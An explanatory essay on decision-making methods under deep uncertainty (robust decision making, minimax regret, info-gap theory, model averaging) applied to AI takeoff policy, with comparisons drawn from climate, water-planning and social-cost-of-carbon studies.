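The most detailed plan for applying these methods to AI comes from *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first part, *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, introduces the methods. The second, *Rebooting AI Governance*, sorts AI governance into the four XLRM groups and recommends an agent-based model, which simulates AI developers, regulators, the public and AI systems as they follow their own rules and react to one another. An analyst would find the futures in which things go badly, search for Pareto-optimal policies in each, and then test those policies over tens of thousands of futures.

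*Rebooting AI Governance* prefers agent-based models to standard economic ones, such as William Nordhaus's climate model DICE, partly because DICE assumes people have perfect foresight. People in a fast takeoff might be surprised or panic, and a model that rules this out could make a government look much more capable than it would be. However, an agent-based model needs a rule for how every kind of actor behaves, and there is little evidence on how companies or ministries would behave during a takeoff. Each rule would add uncertainty to the ensemble. The series sketches two applications, to fairness and to existential risk, but reports no results from either.

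Others have suggested building one open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks could adapt the model to test their own plans. This would save a lot of work, but think tanks that start from the same model may all overlook the same danger. They would also have to find time to learn the method.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes applying the thinking behind RDM to AI companies' safety policies. Mengesha argues that planning around a forecast leads either to gridlock, because nobody can agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence in a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong. Companies already have internal rules about when to hold back a model, but they have no agreed response to some emergencies that involve several organisations, such as a model that escapes from its developer but fails to improve itself.

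Mengesha therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to look for gaps. Organisations with good plans might get access to public computing resources or government contracts, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

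The registry would be useful even if nobody ran a model, because organisations could find out before a crisis that their plans conflict. An analyst could also use the filed plans to model how each organisation would respond, which would supply some of the relationships that an RDM study of takeoff lacks. But companies have reasons to keep their plans vague, as Mengesha acknowledges, since a precise commitment limits what they can do later. The panel would also have to choose the right scenarios, so the problem of who selects the futures remains.

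As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a completed RDM study of AI takeoff. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists RDM among the methods that could help with decisions under deep uncertainty, but finds that their suitability for frontier AI is "largely untested". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reviews five research traditions that could help model the risks of advanced AI, including Bayesian causal inference and probabilistic methods from engineering, but RDM is not among them.

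The closest quantitative work is Gan's model of how a laboratory should divide its compute. Gan uses minimax regret to choose a fixed division under uncertainty about how well safety research works, and finds that committing early usually sacrifices little. The baseline has a single takeoff path, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In a separate analysis of whether compute for safety should come from customers or capability research, Gan also tries takeoffs of 9 and 36 months and finds that the length makes little difference to the answer. This is a useful check on one parameter, but all three takeoffs follow the same equations, so it doesn't test the policy against rival models.

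Gan's regret figures also depend on which policies are compared. They measure each fixed division of compute against the best fixed division a fully informed regulator could have chosen. Elsewhere in the paper, Gan assumes the regulator knows how well safety research works, and also tests rules that devote more compute to safety early and less later. When compute is taken only from customers, and their overall loss is the same, the best of these rules lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent, compared with 58 percent for the best fixed division. A regulator who commits to a fixed division could therefore have almost no regret by Gan's measure and still miss a policy that lowers the probability of catastrophe by another 7 percentage points.

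## How does info-gap analysis choose a policy?

In RDM, a government starts with a wide set of futures, without treating any one as the most likely. If it already has a best estimate, it can instead start there and test how wrong the estimate could be before a policy stopped being good enough. Yakov Ben-Haim, now an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at the Technion in Israel, developed this method and named it info-gap decision theory, after the gap between what people know and what they would need to know to decide responsibly.

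Info-gap theory grew out of work on mechanical reliability, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. An engineer can't know how hard the wind will blow on a building over the next century, but can calculate how far the real wind could exceed the estimate before the building fails. *Introduction to Quantitative Info-Gap Decision Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2026) recommends the method for deep uncertainty, especially when probabilities are unavailable or highly uncertain.

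### How much error a policy can tolerate

The analyst begins with a best estimate of the unknown quantity and draws a set of possible values around it, U(h). When h is zero, the set contains only the estimate. As h grows the set widens, and each larger set includes all the smaller ones. The government then states the lowest payoff it would accept, c. The robustness of a policy q is:

robustness(q, c) = the largest h for which R(q, u) ≥ c for every u in U(h)

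R(q, u) is the payoff of policy q if the true value is u. For each policy, the analyst widens the set of possible values until the worst value in it would bring the payoff below c, the minimum acceptable payoff. The government chooses the policy that allows the widest set.

In the decision table, let f be the unknown weight on the fast model, with the other two models sharing the rest equally. Suppose the government's best estimate of f is 0.10. Then U(h) contains every weight from 0 to 1 that is within h of 0.10.

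| Policy | Average payoff | Payoff at f = 0.10 | Robustness if 60 required | Robustness if 70 required |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proceed | 85 − 85f | 76.5 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Prepare | 85 − 50f | 80.0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Cap | 67.5 − 2.5f | 67.3 | any error | fails at the estimate |
| Halt | 35 + 40f | 39.0 | fails at the estimate | fails at the estimate |

Prepare's payoff falls to 60 when f reaches 0.50, which is 0.40 above the estimate, so its robustness is 0.40. Cap's payoff is always between 65 and 67.5, so it meets a requirement of 60 whatever the true weight is, but a government that requires 70 has to rule it out. Prepare then has the highest robustness, at 0.20.

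The government's requirement has changed, but its beliefs about AI have not. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls this preference reversal and thinks it is how people should decide. He describes a choice between a familiar technology with modest results and a new one that looks better but is much less certain. He argues that you should keep the familiar one if it reliably does what you need, and that otherwise you have to risk using the new one. Cap is like the familiar technology, and Prepare is like the new one. Prepare does almost 13 points better at the estimate, but it loses half a point for every percentage point added to f.

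The switch happens at a requirement of about 66.6 points. At that level, both policies fail once f passes 0.37, which is also the weight at which Cap overtakes Prepare on average payoff. A government that requires the 80 points that Prepare yields at the estimate has no margin, because Prepare yields less than that at any weight above 0.10.

Ben-Haim borrows the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisficing" for seeking an outcome that is good enough instead of the best. He thinks people often do this even when they talk about maximising. Stockbrokers may advertise that they can maximise a client's wealth, but at the end of the year they boast of beating other brokers, which is a much lower standard.

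### When an error would help

The government's estimate could also be wrong in a way that improves the outcome. Ben-Haim measures this with opportuneness, which uses a hoped-for payoff w in place of the required one:

opportuneness(q, w) = the smallest h for which R(q, u) ≥ w for at least one u in U(h)

A low number is good because a small error could then be enough to produce the windfall. Suppose the government hopes for 82 points. Prepare would reach 82 if f were 0.04 below the estimate, and Proceed would if f were 0.06 below. Cap and Halt can't reach 82 at any weight.

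Prepare beats Proceed on both measures, but a government that requires 60 points must still choose between Prepare and Cap. Cap meets that requirement whatever the error in f, while Prepare can score as much as 85. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust policies, or giving up a little robustness when that greatly improves the chance of a windfall. He notes that analysts in health and technological safety care mostly about robustness. A government worried about takeoff probably would too.

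### Sniedovich's criticism

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap for years and calls it "voodoo decision theory". In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he argues that info-gap is neither new nor suited to severe uncertainty.

The claim that info-gap analysis isn't new is based on comparing it with maximin, a rule Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s that picks the option with the best worst outcome. Sniedovich illustrates maximin with envelopes of money. One contains 201 or 202 dollars, while another might contain as little as 2 dollars or as much as 500 million. Someone following maximin takes the first.

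To show that info-gap is a form of maximin, Sniedovich has the decision maker choose a policy and a value of h together:

the largest, over q and h, of the smallest, over u in U(h), of h × [R(q, u) ≥ c]

The bracket equals 1 if the policy meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If the requirement is 70, Prepare with an h of 0.20 has a worst-case score of 0.20. With an h of 0.21, its worst-case score is zero, because f could be 0.31, where Prepare's payoff is only 69.5. Prepare with an h of 0.20 therefore has the best worst-case score, and it is the info-gap answer.

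The proof is sound, and it undermines the claim in Ben-Haim's 2006 book that info-gap is "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". But a government that applied maximin directly to payoffs might still choose a different policy. The next table shows each policy's lowest average payoff as h grows.

| h | Weights allowed | Proceed | Prepare | Cap | Halt |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
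| 0 | 0.10 only | 76.5 | 80.0 | 67.3 | 39.0 |
| 0.10 | 0 to 0.20 | 68.0 | 75.0 | 67.0 | 35.0 |
| 0.20 | 0 to 0.30 | 59.5 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.40 | 0 to 0.50 | 42.5 | 60.0 | 66.3 | 35.0 |
| 0.90 | 0 to 1 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 | 35.0 |

In the top row, the government trusts its estimate completely, and choosing the policy with the highest number is the same as averaging the models. In the bottom row, it allows for every possible weight, and the same rule is ordinary maximin, which chooses Cap. Ecologists who use info-gap describe it as a generalisation of maximin for this reason. Sniedovich (2011) quotes their description with some scorn in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, but if the table is useful, it matters little to a government whether the method is new.

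Sniedovich's objection to the estimate is more damaging. Ben-Haim recommends info-gap when the estimate may be badly wrong, yet the analyst measures every policy's robustness from that estimate. Suppose the government's advisers had put f at 0.90 instead of 0.10. Proceed, Prepare and Cap would all score below the required 70 at that estimate. Only Halt would qualify, by a margin of 0.025, because it scores exactly 70 when f is 0.875. The change in the estimate would lead the government to stop frontier AI development instead of leaving the pace of AI development alone.

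Sniedovich's example is an investor who divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the investor estimates that the assets will return 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60 percent in the first. Different estimates can move that share anywhere from zero to 100 percent. An investor with no idea what the assets will return has no reason to prefer one of these shares to another.

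He also proves that a policy's robustness doesn't depend on the full range of possibilities, as long as that range extends past the point where the policy fails. With 70 required and an estimate of 0.10, Prepare's robustness is 0.20 whether experts think f could be as high as 0.35 or 1, even though most people would say the uncertainty is far more severe in the second case.

The analyst also stops searching at the nearest failure. In a more complicated model, a policy might fail only when f was between 0.12 and 0.14. Its robustness would be 0.02, so it would rank below Prepare, even though Prepare fails whenever f is above 0.30. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, Sniedovich (2010) equates info-gap robustness with the radius of stability, which measures how far a system can move from a given point before it fails. Researchers have used that measure since about 1960 to study small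 disturbances. He concludes that if the estimate is good, the uncertainty isn't severe, and if the estimate is poor, users of info-gap have no reason to search only around it.

### Can the method survive the criticism?

Ben-Haim replied in 2012 that maximin and info-gap answer different questions. Analysts use maximin to find out how bad the worst case is, so they have to specify that case. With info-gap, they find out how wrong the models can be while the outcome stays acceptable, which doesn't require a limit on the error. Ben-Haim's example is long-range climate models, where scientific disputes may prevent anyone from confidently setting such a limit.

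This is a fair reply for some of the numbers in takeoff models, such as the ceiling on software efficiency, because nobody can say with confidence where the range should end. But it doesn't help with f, because a weight can't be more than 1. The government can check every weight without a best estimate. With 70 required, Proceed qualifies up to 0.18, Prepare up to 0.30, and Halt from 0.875 upwards. No policy qualifies between 0.30 and 0.875, which is more than half the range.

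Ben-Haim also rejects the label "local". He argues that people can trust a policy over a wide range if its robustness is large, and only near the estimate if it is small. He is partly right. With 60 required, for example, Cap qualifies at every weight, so the analysis chooses it whether the estimate is 0.90 or 0.10, but this also means that the estimate doesn't affect the choice.

Someone has to judge whether Prepare's robustness of 0.20 is large. Ben-Haim accepts that the analyst must make this judgement, but it requires some idea of how wrong the estimate could be, which the government didn't have. Changing the definition of a fast takeoff alone, from more than three years of progress in one year to more than ten, would lower Davidson and Houlden's estimate of its probability by about 0.40, twice Prepare's robustness.

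Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust choice is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. He points to evidence of info-gap strategies among foraging animals and in financial markets, where competition should eliminate poor strategies. The argument holds for Proceed and Prepare. With 60 required, Proceed succeeds when f is at most 0.29 and Prepare succeeds when f is at most 0.50, so Prepare succeeds whenever Proceed does. Prepare is therefore at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are.

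Info-gap analysis doesn't work when policies fail in opposite directions. Suppose the government can't enforce a cap, estimates f at 0.50 and requires 45 points. Prepare meets the requirement if f is at most 0.80, and Halt meets it if f is at least 0.25. Prepare is more robust because it tolerates an error of 0.30 in the estimate, compared with 0.25 for Halt. But if f is more likely to be above 0.80 than below 0.25, Halt is the better bet. Ben-Haim himself says that the link between robustness and probability doesn't always hold.

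The ranking in this example also depends on how the analyst measures error. Prepare would fail if the true weight were more than 1.6 times the estimate, while Halt would fail only if the true weight were less than half of it. Halt is therefore more robust if the analyst measures error as a ratio, but neither scale is obviously right.

Ecologists have been among the method's main users. Regan and colleagues (2005) applied it to an earlier analysis of how to save the Sumatran rhino, to see how errors in the probabilities and values would affect the ranking of the options. One of them, Mark Burgman, replied to Sniedovich that officials eventually have to act, for example by buying a nature reserve or building a fence, and then want to know how wrong the estimate behind that decision could be before the result became unacceptable. In *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental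 decision-making*, Sniedovich (2008) answered that ecologists had instead been using info-gap to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty, and he quoted Burgman's own papers as evidence. Burgman describes a sensible use of the method, but Sniedovich is right that its users had claimed it could do more.

Some users of info-gap analysis tried to justify starting from the estimate. In work on flood risk, Jim Hall and a co-author assumed that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. Sniedovich objected that this assumption isn't part of Ben-Haim's theory, which is supposed to work without likelihoods. The assumption would make searching around the estimate much more reasonable, but a government that accepts it has started to assign probabilities and might as well state them.

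McCarthy (2014), an ecologist who had published several info-gap papers, tests the method in *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions*. In his example, a manager must decide how long to search a site for an invasive plant without knowing how easy the plant is to find or how much it would cost to miss it. When McCarthy varied the initial estimates and the way the sets of possible values widened around them, the most robust search time changed. A manager with no good reason to prefer one version of the analysis would have no basis for choosing a search time.

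Burgman and Helen Regan had defended info-gap by arguing that analysts often can't guess a probability distribution reliably. McCarthy answers that choosing an estimate and a family of sets around it is much the same kind of guess as choosing a median and a distribution. He agrees with critics that info-gap can't handle as much uncertainty as its supporters claim, but still thinks it helps test decisions near a reasonable estimate. Sniedovich (2014) was more critical, writing in *Response to Burgman and Regan* that older methods had already met any need that info-gap might have met.

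By 2013, ecologists had published more than 20 studies that used info-gap, but this is weak evidence that it works. In *What is Info-Gap Theory?*, a discussion on his blog, Gelman (2009) gave no verdict on the method itself, but suggested that there are many ways to solve a statistical problem well and that people tend to credit the method when they should credit the analyst.

### When info-gap suits takeoff

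An AI company could reasonably use info-gap for a narrow decision where it has one trusted estimate and one clear minimum requirement. Suppose its test results suggest that in 12 months it will have a model that can help design a pathogen, and it must protect the model from theft by then. One security plan takes nine months, and a more expensive plan takes six. The cheaper plan works if the model arrives up to three months early, and the more expensive plan works if it arrives up to six months early. The company can see that the extra money pays for three more months of margin without needing a probability distribution, and the requirement comes from the danger itself. It still has to judge whether its forecast could be off by six months.

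The choice between Proceed, Prepare, Cap and Halt is much harder to fit into this form. Forecasters don't share a trusted estimate of f, and the government would have to justify its minimum requirement, as it would a pass mark in RDM. Putting all the disagreement into f also hides some of it. If the gradual model received all the remaining weight instead of half, Prepare's robustness at a requirement of 70 would fall from 0.20 to 0.12. And no value of f represents a future in which all three models are wrong. According to a 2010 policy brief from the London School of Economics, info-gap covers uncertain parameters but not changes in a model's structure. Ben-Haim does allow for uncertainty about the shape of an equation, but the analyst still has to start from one version of it.

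A government that still wants to use info-gap should repeat the analysis from several estimates, as Sniedovich advises. If the requirement is 60, Cap wins from estimates of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, so officials who disagree about takeoff could still agree on the policy. If the requirement is 70, Prepare wins from 0.10, no policy meets the requirement from 0.50, and Halt wins from 0.90. The officials would then have to settle their disagreement about f, lower the requirement or look for a better policy. With enough estimates, the analyst is again testing policies across a wide set of futures, as in RDM.

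## What happened when two methods were run on the same problem?

Nobody has published a comparison of these methods on AI takeoff, but researchers have compared them on climate policy and water supply. Climate economists, like takeoff forecasters, have to advise governments before anyone knows which of their models is right.

### One hundred climate models

The closest parallel to the takeoff problem is a July 2026 paper by Lisa Rennels of Stanford University and five colleagues. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* splits climate-economy models into four parts and combines published versions of each part in every possible way, which gives 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 100 model structures.

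| Part | Versions | What the versions disagree about |
|---|---:|---|
| Society | 5 | Population, economic growth and emissions if governments adopt no new climate policy |
| Climate | 2 | How much a given amount of CO2 warms the planet |
| Cutting emissions | 2 | Whether the world can remove more CO2 than it emits after 2050 or only after 2100 |
| Damage | 5 | How much warming costs the economy, and whether the losses persist |

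For each structure, Rennels and colleagues calculated the best path of emissions cuts if that structure were right. They tested each of the 100 paths in all 100 structures and calculated the regrets, as in the decision table. They averaged over the uncertain numbers inside each structure but did not assign probabilities to the structures themselves.

The path chosen by minimax regret reaches net zero CO2 emissions in 2050 and soon starts removing CO2 from the air. About 80 percent of the 100 paths reach net zero later than that, and 30 percent do so only after 2100. Peak warming on the minimax path averages 2.2°C across the structures and is 2.6°C in the worst of them, but it can reach 5°C on the other paths. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the highest average welfare when every structure has equal weight. That path reaches net zero nearly thirty years after the minimax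 path.

According to the study, this is because emitting too much usually does more harm than emitting too little. If the world emits about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best path for the true structure, the average regret is about four times as high, and the largest regret about fifteen times as high, as if it emits that much less. The worst cases come from a damage model in which warming slows economic growth, so the losses build up over time. In the other four damage models, warming reduces output in a given year without affecting later growth. Optimistic assumptions about society also cause large regrets, because a path designed for a world with naturally low emissions cuts them far too little in a world with high emissions.

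Another result in the study suggests that the thirty-year gap comes more from the list of policies than from aversion to regret. Rennels and colleagues also picked the path with the smallest mean regret. That path too reaches zero in 2050, though it takes several decades longer to start removing more CO2 than the world emits. As the decision table showed, the policy with the smallest mean regret is always the one with the highest average payoff under equal weights, so averaging would also lead to choosing a path that reaches zero in 2050 when the choice is among these 100 paths.

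The slower path wasn't on that list. A computer search designed it separately to maximise average welfare, and the search could choose a path that no single structure would recommend. If the search worked and had the same limits on how fast emissions could fall, the slower path's mean regret must be at least as low as that of either 2050 path. The minimax regret path had to come from the 100 on the list. A fairer comparison would let the computer design a path for each rule.

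Listing policies the same way would leave Cap out of the decision table, because Cap isn't the best policy under any of the takeoff models. Minimax regret would then lead to Prepare, even though Cap's largest regret is smaller. Anyone who repeats the study for takeoff should add compromise policies by hand or search for them by computer.

The damage model behind the largest regrets implied that, over several centuries, warming would make cold countries such as Finland and Mongolia thousands of times richer, so Rennels and colleagues capped any country's gain at 500 percent of its normal output. Davidson and Houlden cap software efficiency in their takeoff model for a similar reason. Such limits are necessary, but under minimax regret a limit in one extreme model can affect the policy for everyone.

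### Average results and worst cases

An earlier climate study makes a cleaner comparison because each rule was used to design its own path. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, started from a 2007 version of Nordhaus's DICE model. They added the possibility that the Atlantic's overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents, would shut down if CO2 passed an uncertain threshold. They combined 11 values for the climate's sensitivity to CO2, 11 for the trend in emissions per unit of output, 11 for the damage from a shutdown, and two cases for whether the circulation was vulnerable to warming. This made 2,662 equally likely futures (11 × 11 × 11 × 2).

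The usual rule in climate economics maximises average welfare over all the futures. McInerney and colleagues compared it with this rule:

score = β × (average over all futures) + (1 − β) × (average over the worst 1 percent)

β measures how much the government trusts its probabilities. If β is 1, the rule is plain averaging, and if β is 0, it counts only the worst 1 percent of futures, about 27 of them. The other new rule maximises the average while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst 1 percent. The two new rules produced practically the same set of paths, so a government could use whichever it found easier to explain.

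Under plain averaging, the recommended cut in emissions by 2100 was about 40 percent. With all the weight on the worst futures, it was about 80 percent. McInerney and colleagues measured welfare on a scale from 0 to 100, which covers the range of outcomes if nobody cuts emissions. Switching from plain averaging to the most cautious weighting lowered average welfare by about 3 points at most and raised welfare in the worst futures by more than 10. Most of the loss came as the weighting approached that extreme, where a small further improvement in the worst futures required a large drop in average welfare. A government could stop before that point and get most of the protection while giving up little average welfare.

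The averaging path was the best of the three that McInerney and colleagues compared if the climate turned out to be insensitive to CO2, and the worst if it turned out to be very sensitive. They don't say which rule a government should use, because they regard that as a value judgement for the decision maker.

The study also tested what would happen if the world learned in 2075 whether the circulation was vulnerable. A government that averaged over possible futures would hardly change its plans, because the threshold had little effect on them. A government that cared only about the worst futures wouldn't change much either, because it would still fear a very sensitive climate. The news made a clear difference only to a government between these extremes. Similarly, a test for fast takeoff is useless to a government that would halt, or proceed, whatever the result.

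### RDM against info-gap

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012), Hall, Lempert and colleagues compared RDM and info-gap on a climate problem with an uncertain threshold. The team included leading users of both methods, such as Hall for info-gap and Lempert for RDM. They concluded that the methods "reach similar but not identical policy recommendations".

Hall and colleagues found that the methods differ in the order of analysis, in how they treat gains and losses, and in how they handle imprecise probabilities. An info-gap analyst starts from an estimate and a required standard, while an RDM analyst starts from a wide set of futures. Info-gap measures possible windfalls separately, whereas the regret measure in RDM counts a missed windfall as a loss.

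These differences can change the chosen policy. Suppose two researchers compared the methods on the decision table, both starting info-gap from a weight of 0.10 on the fast model. A researcher who required 60 points would find that info-gap and minimax regret agree on Cap, while one who required 70 would find that they conflict.

Sniedovich reviewed a draft of the study in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* and was predictably hostile. The draft used the same number of futures as McInerney and colleagues and compared only four strategies, for a total of 10,648 payoffs. Sniedovich couldn't see why anyone would search around an estimate when a computer could check every payoff. He also complained that the draft didn't publish the payoffs, so nobody could reproduce the results. Both are fair points. The small number of strategies also makes the agreement between the two methods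 less impressive, since even quite different methods could easily pick the same option from a list of four.

In the draft, Hall and colleagues wrote that neither method strictly ranks the options, and that both summarise trade-offs to inform people's judgement. Sniedovich objected that Ben-Haim tells people to choose the most robust option. But if officials only use the methods to inform a discussion, it matters less that the recommendations differ.

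### A water shortage in Sussex

Water planners have found larger differences. In a 2013 study, Evgenii Matrosov and colleagues ran RDM and info-gap on a water system and got different "best" plans, according to *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, by Roach, Kapelan and colleagues. Roach and colleagues compared info-gap with robust optimisation for Sussex North, a part of south-east England with a serious water shortage. In robust optimisation, an algorithm designs plans and scores each one by the share of futures in which it succeeds.

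Both methods used 72scenarios for river flows and four for demand, which made 288 futures over 50 years. A plan succeeded in a future if the risk of shortage was no higher than it had been over the previous 50 years. For info-gap, Roach and colleagues ranked the scenarios by severity, started from the middle one and worked outwards for as long as the plan kept succeeding. For robust optimisation, they counted the plan's successes across all 288 futures.

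The info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness. Under info-gap, a plan had to cost more than £60 million to succeed in even 2 percent of the futures. The info-gap plans usually included a large new reservoir at the start, while robust optimisation tended to select a cheaper scheme to reuse treated waste water, followed by other sources. Both methods selected some of the same projects, including a new place to take water from the River Arun. Their plans also added more water sooner than the local water company had planned.

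Info-gap's plans cost more because its search could stop at a plan's nearest failure. Suppose one scenario has a severe early drought but a mild shortage overall, while another has a worse total shortage that comes later. A plan that adds water gradually might fail in the first and succeed in the second. If the first comes earlier in the ranking, the search may stop there and never count the plan's success in the second. The analysis then favours a more expensive plan that succeeds in both.

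Takeoff futures would be just as hard to rank. A sudden jump in AI capability next year, followed by slow progress, might overwhelm a government that could have coped with a much faster takeoff five years later. If an analyst using info-gap ranked the futures by overall speed, they could reject a policy because it failed in the first case without ever testing it in the second.

This study gave less support to Sniedovich's criticism of the starting point. Roach and colleagues repeated the info-gap analysis starting from a milder scenario and a harsher one, and the recommended plans hardly changed, especially the more robust ones. A plan that succeeds in most of the futures will usually succeed in all three starting scenarios. This result may not carry over to takeoff, where a different estimate could change the recommended policy from Prepare to Halt. Roach and colleagues also think the starting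 point could matter more in a more complicated problem.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. Robust optimisation refined its plans over 500 rounds, while info-gap was limited to 28,000 randomly generated plans. Roach and colleagues think this made little difference because there were few projects to combine. They had also devised a new version of info-gap to handle separate scenarios, so some of the extra cost may come from their version.

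### When the methods disagree

The type of measure may matter more than the choice among closely related measures. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) proposed a taxonomy for comparing RDM, info-gap and similar methods. Rennels and colleagues cite it as evidence that different measures of regret tend to rank policies in the same order. They warn that measures based on meeting a standard, which they didn't test, could give quite different rankings.

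Lopsided losses don't always make the methods disagree either. Prepare scores 35 in a fast takeoff in the decision table, but suppose nobody had agreed on that score. Averaging with equal weights chooses Prepare if the score is above 30 and Cap if it is below. Minimax regret switches between the same two policies at 40, so the methods disagree only if the score is between 30 and 40. If preparation would work so badly in a fast takeoff that it scored below 30, both methods choose Cap.

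The two methods give different answers over a much wider range of scores if the government thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely. With a weight of 0.1 on the fast model, averaging still favors Prepare unless Prepare's score in a fast takeoff falls below −92.5. Minimax regret doesn't use the weight, so it still switches away from Prepare at 40. The methods therefore differ most on dangers that the government considers severe but unlikely, which is probably how some officials see a fast takeoff.

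The list of policies can matter as much as the losses. McInerney and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lempert and Myles Collins, who modelled a lake that could suddenly deteriorate if pollution passed an unknown level. They found robust strategies preferable to maximising the expected result when the uncertain damage could be catastrophic and the decision makers had enough options to find a robust one. A government that can only proceed or halt has no good compromise to choose, whichever method it uses.

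These studies compare what the methods recommend inside a model. None of them tested whether governments that used one method did better than governments that used another. Inside a model, a path designed to maximise average welfare will have the highest average, and a path designed for the worst cases will do best in them. The models can show how much average welfare a government must give up to do better in the worst cases, but not whether the exchange is worthwhile.

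Robust policies are not necessarily more cautious, even though the robust paths in both climate studies cut emissions faster than the averaging paths did. Rennels and colleagues used five damage models but only two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, which differed in when the world could start removing more CO2 than it emitted. They acknowledge that few usable cost models exist. With a wider range of costs, they might have found more futures in which rapid cuts were a serious mistake. A takeoff study could have the same bias if it included many ways for AI to become dangerous but few ways for a cap to fail.

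A robust rule can also recommend less caution than averaging. Suppose a cap would obstruct more useful work than the decision table assumes, so that Cap scores 55 with bottlenecks instead of 65. Its largest regret rises to 45, so Prepare, whose largest regret is 40, is the minimax regret choice. A government that averaged the scores, giving a fast takeoff a 50 percent chance and the other two models 25 percent each, would still choose Cap, by 63.8 points to 60.

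## How have public planners used these methods?

Of the methods public planners have tried on real disagreements between models, averaging has the longest record. In 2010, US officials averaged three climate-economy models to put a price on carbon emissions. Later administrations abolished the price, revived it and abolished it again.

### Averaging three climate models

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of CO2. If it is $20, a rule that prevents a million tonnes of emissions is credited with $20 million in benefits in the government's cost-benefit analysis. Before 2008, US agencies generally left this benefit out. That year an appeals court sent a fuel economy rule back to the Department of Transportation, calling the omission "arbitrary and capricious", according to the National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017). Agencies then chose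 their own values. One Department of Transportation rule used $2 a tonne for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide.

In 2009 the Obama administration formed a working group to agree on one set of values for the social cost of carbon. The group decided by consensus and did no new climate modelling. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) explains how it combined three existing models, Nordhaus's DICE, Chris Hope's PAGE and Richard Tol's FUND. Analysts ran each model once, ran it again with a little more CO2, and added up the extra damage in every year to 2300, using a discount rate to give later damage less weight.

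The models disagreed mainly about how much harm warming does. FUND, for example, left out catastrophic damage, which the other two included. The working group ran all three with the same five scenarios for growth and emissions, and the same probabilities for how strongly the climate responds to CO2. It then gave each model equal weight. The next table shows each model's average result across the five scenarios, for a tonne emitted in 2010.

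| Model | 5% discount rate | 3% discount rate | 2.5% discount rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DICE | $9.0 | $28.3 | $42.2 |
| PAGE | $6.5 | $29.9 | $49.4 |
| FUND | −$1.4 | $6.0 | $13.6 |
| Equal-weight average | $4.7 | $21.4 | $35.1 |

The central value was $21, although two models' average damage estimates were near $30 and the third's was $6. At the highest discount rate, FUND implied that an extra tonne of CO2 did slightly more good than harm.

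The working group published a separate value for each of three discount rates rather than averaging across them, because it found no consensus on how to value harm to later generations. It added a fourth value, $65, for unusually bad outcomes. Keeping the rates separate was sensible, since the discount rate is partly an ethical choice that climate data can't settle. But the choice of rate changed the result more than sevenfold, so an official who cared about the result had more to gain from arguing about the rate than about the models.

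Equal weights could also decide a close case. Suppose a regulation costs $20 per tonne of emissions it prevents and has no other benefits. It passes under averaging, because $21.4 is more than $20. It fails under minimax regret, because adopting it wastes $14 a tonne if FUND is right, while rejecting it loses only about $10 a tonne if PAGE is right. Minimax regret leads to less climate protection than averaging here because the outlying model is the optimistic one.

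The values rose in 2013, when the central estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 went from $26 to $43. The weights hadn't changed, but the average rose because the modellers had revised their models, for instance by adding more detail on sea-level rise. A government that averaged takeoff models would also have seen its average change when the AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025.

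### What the National Academies objected to

The working group asked the National Academies to review its method, and in a 2017 report they recommended that the group stop averaging whole models. Even when all three models had the same climate sensitivity, their climate components responded differently to the same emissions. The National Academies found that these differences came from "uncoordinated modeling choices" by the individual developers, not from rival scientific views of the climate. The spread between the models was therefore a poor measure of what scientists didn't know.

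The report proposed splitting the calculation into four modules: population, growth and emissions; climate; damage; and discounting. Specialists would build each module from the best evidence in their field and state its uncertainty. The National Academies also wanted an update about every five years, with outside review. The main risk is that this design can miss interactions between modules, such as when damage from warming slows economic growth and so reduces emissions.

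Takeoff modellers could use the same approach. Two models may give different dates because one uses an outdated figure for how fast companies are buying chips, a difference not worth preserving. Modellers could share one module for compute growth and keep rival versions only for questions that are really in dispute, such as how easily AI labour replaces compute. A government averaging the models' results would then know which disagreements remained between them.

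The National Academies also warned against basing very large policies on the carbon price, which was designed for rules that change global emissions very slightly, such as a fuel standard. This warning matters more for takeoff than the previous one because Cap and Halt are large policies that would alter the course of takeoff itself.

### Abolished, revived and abolished again

On 28 March 2017, soon after the review came out, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its reports (*Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, Issues in Science and Technology). President Biden revived the group in 2021, and it returned to the old method and set an interim value of $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020.

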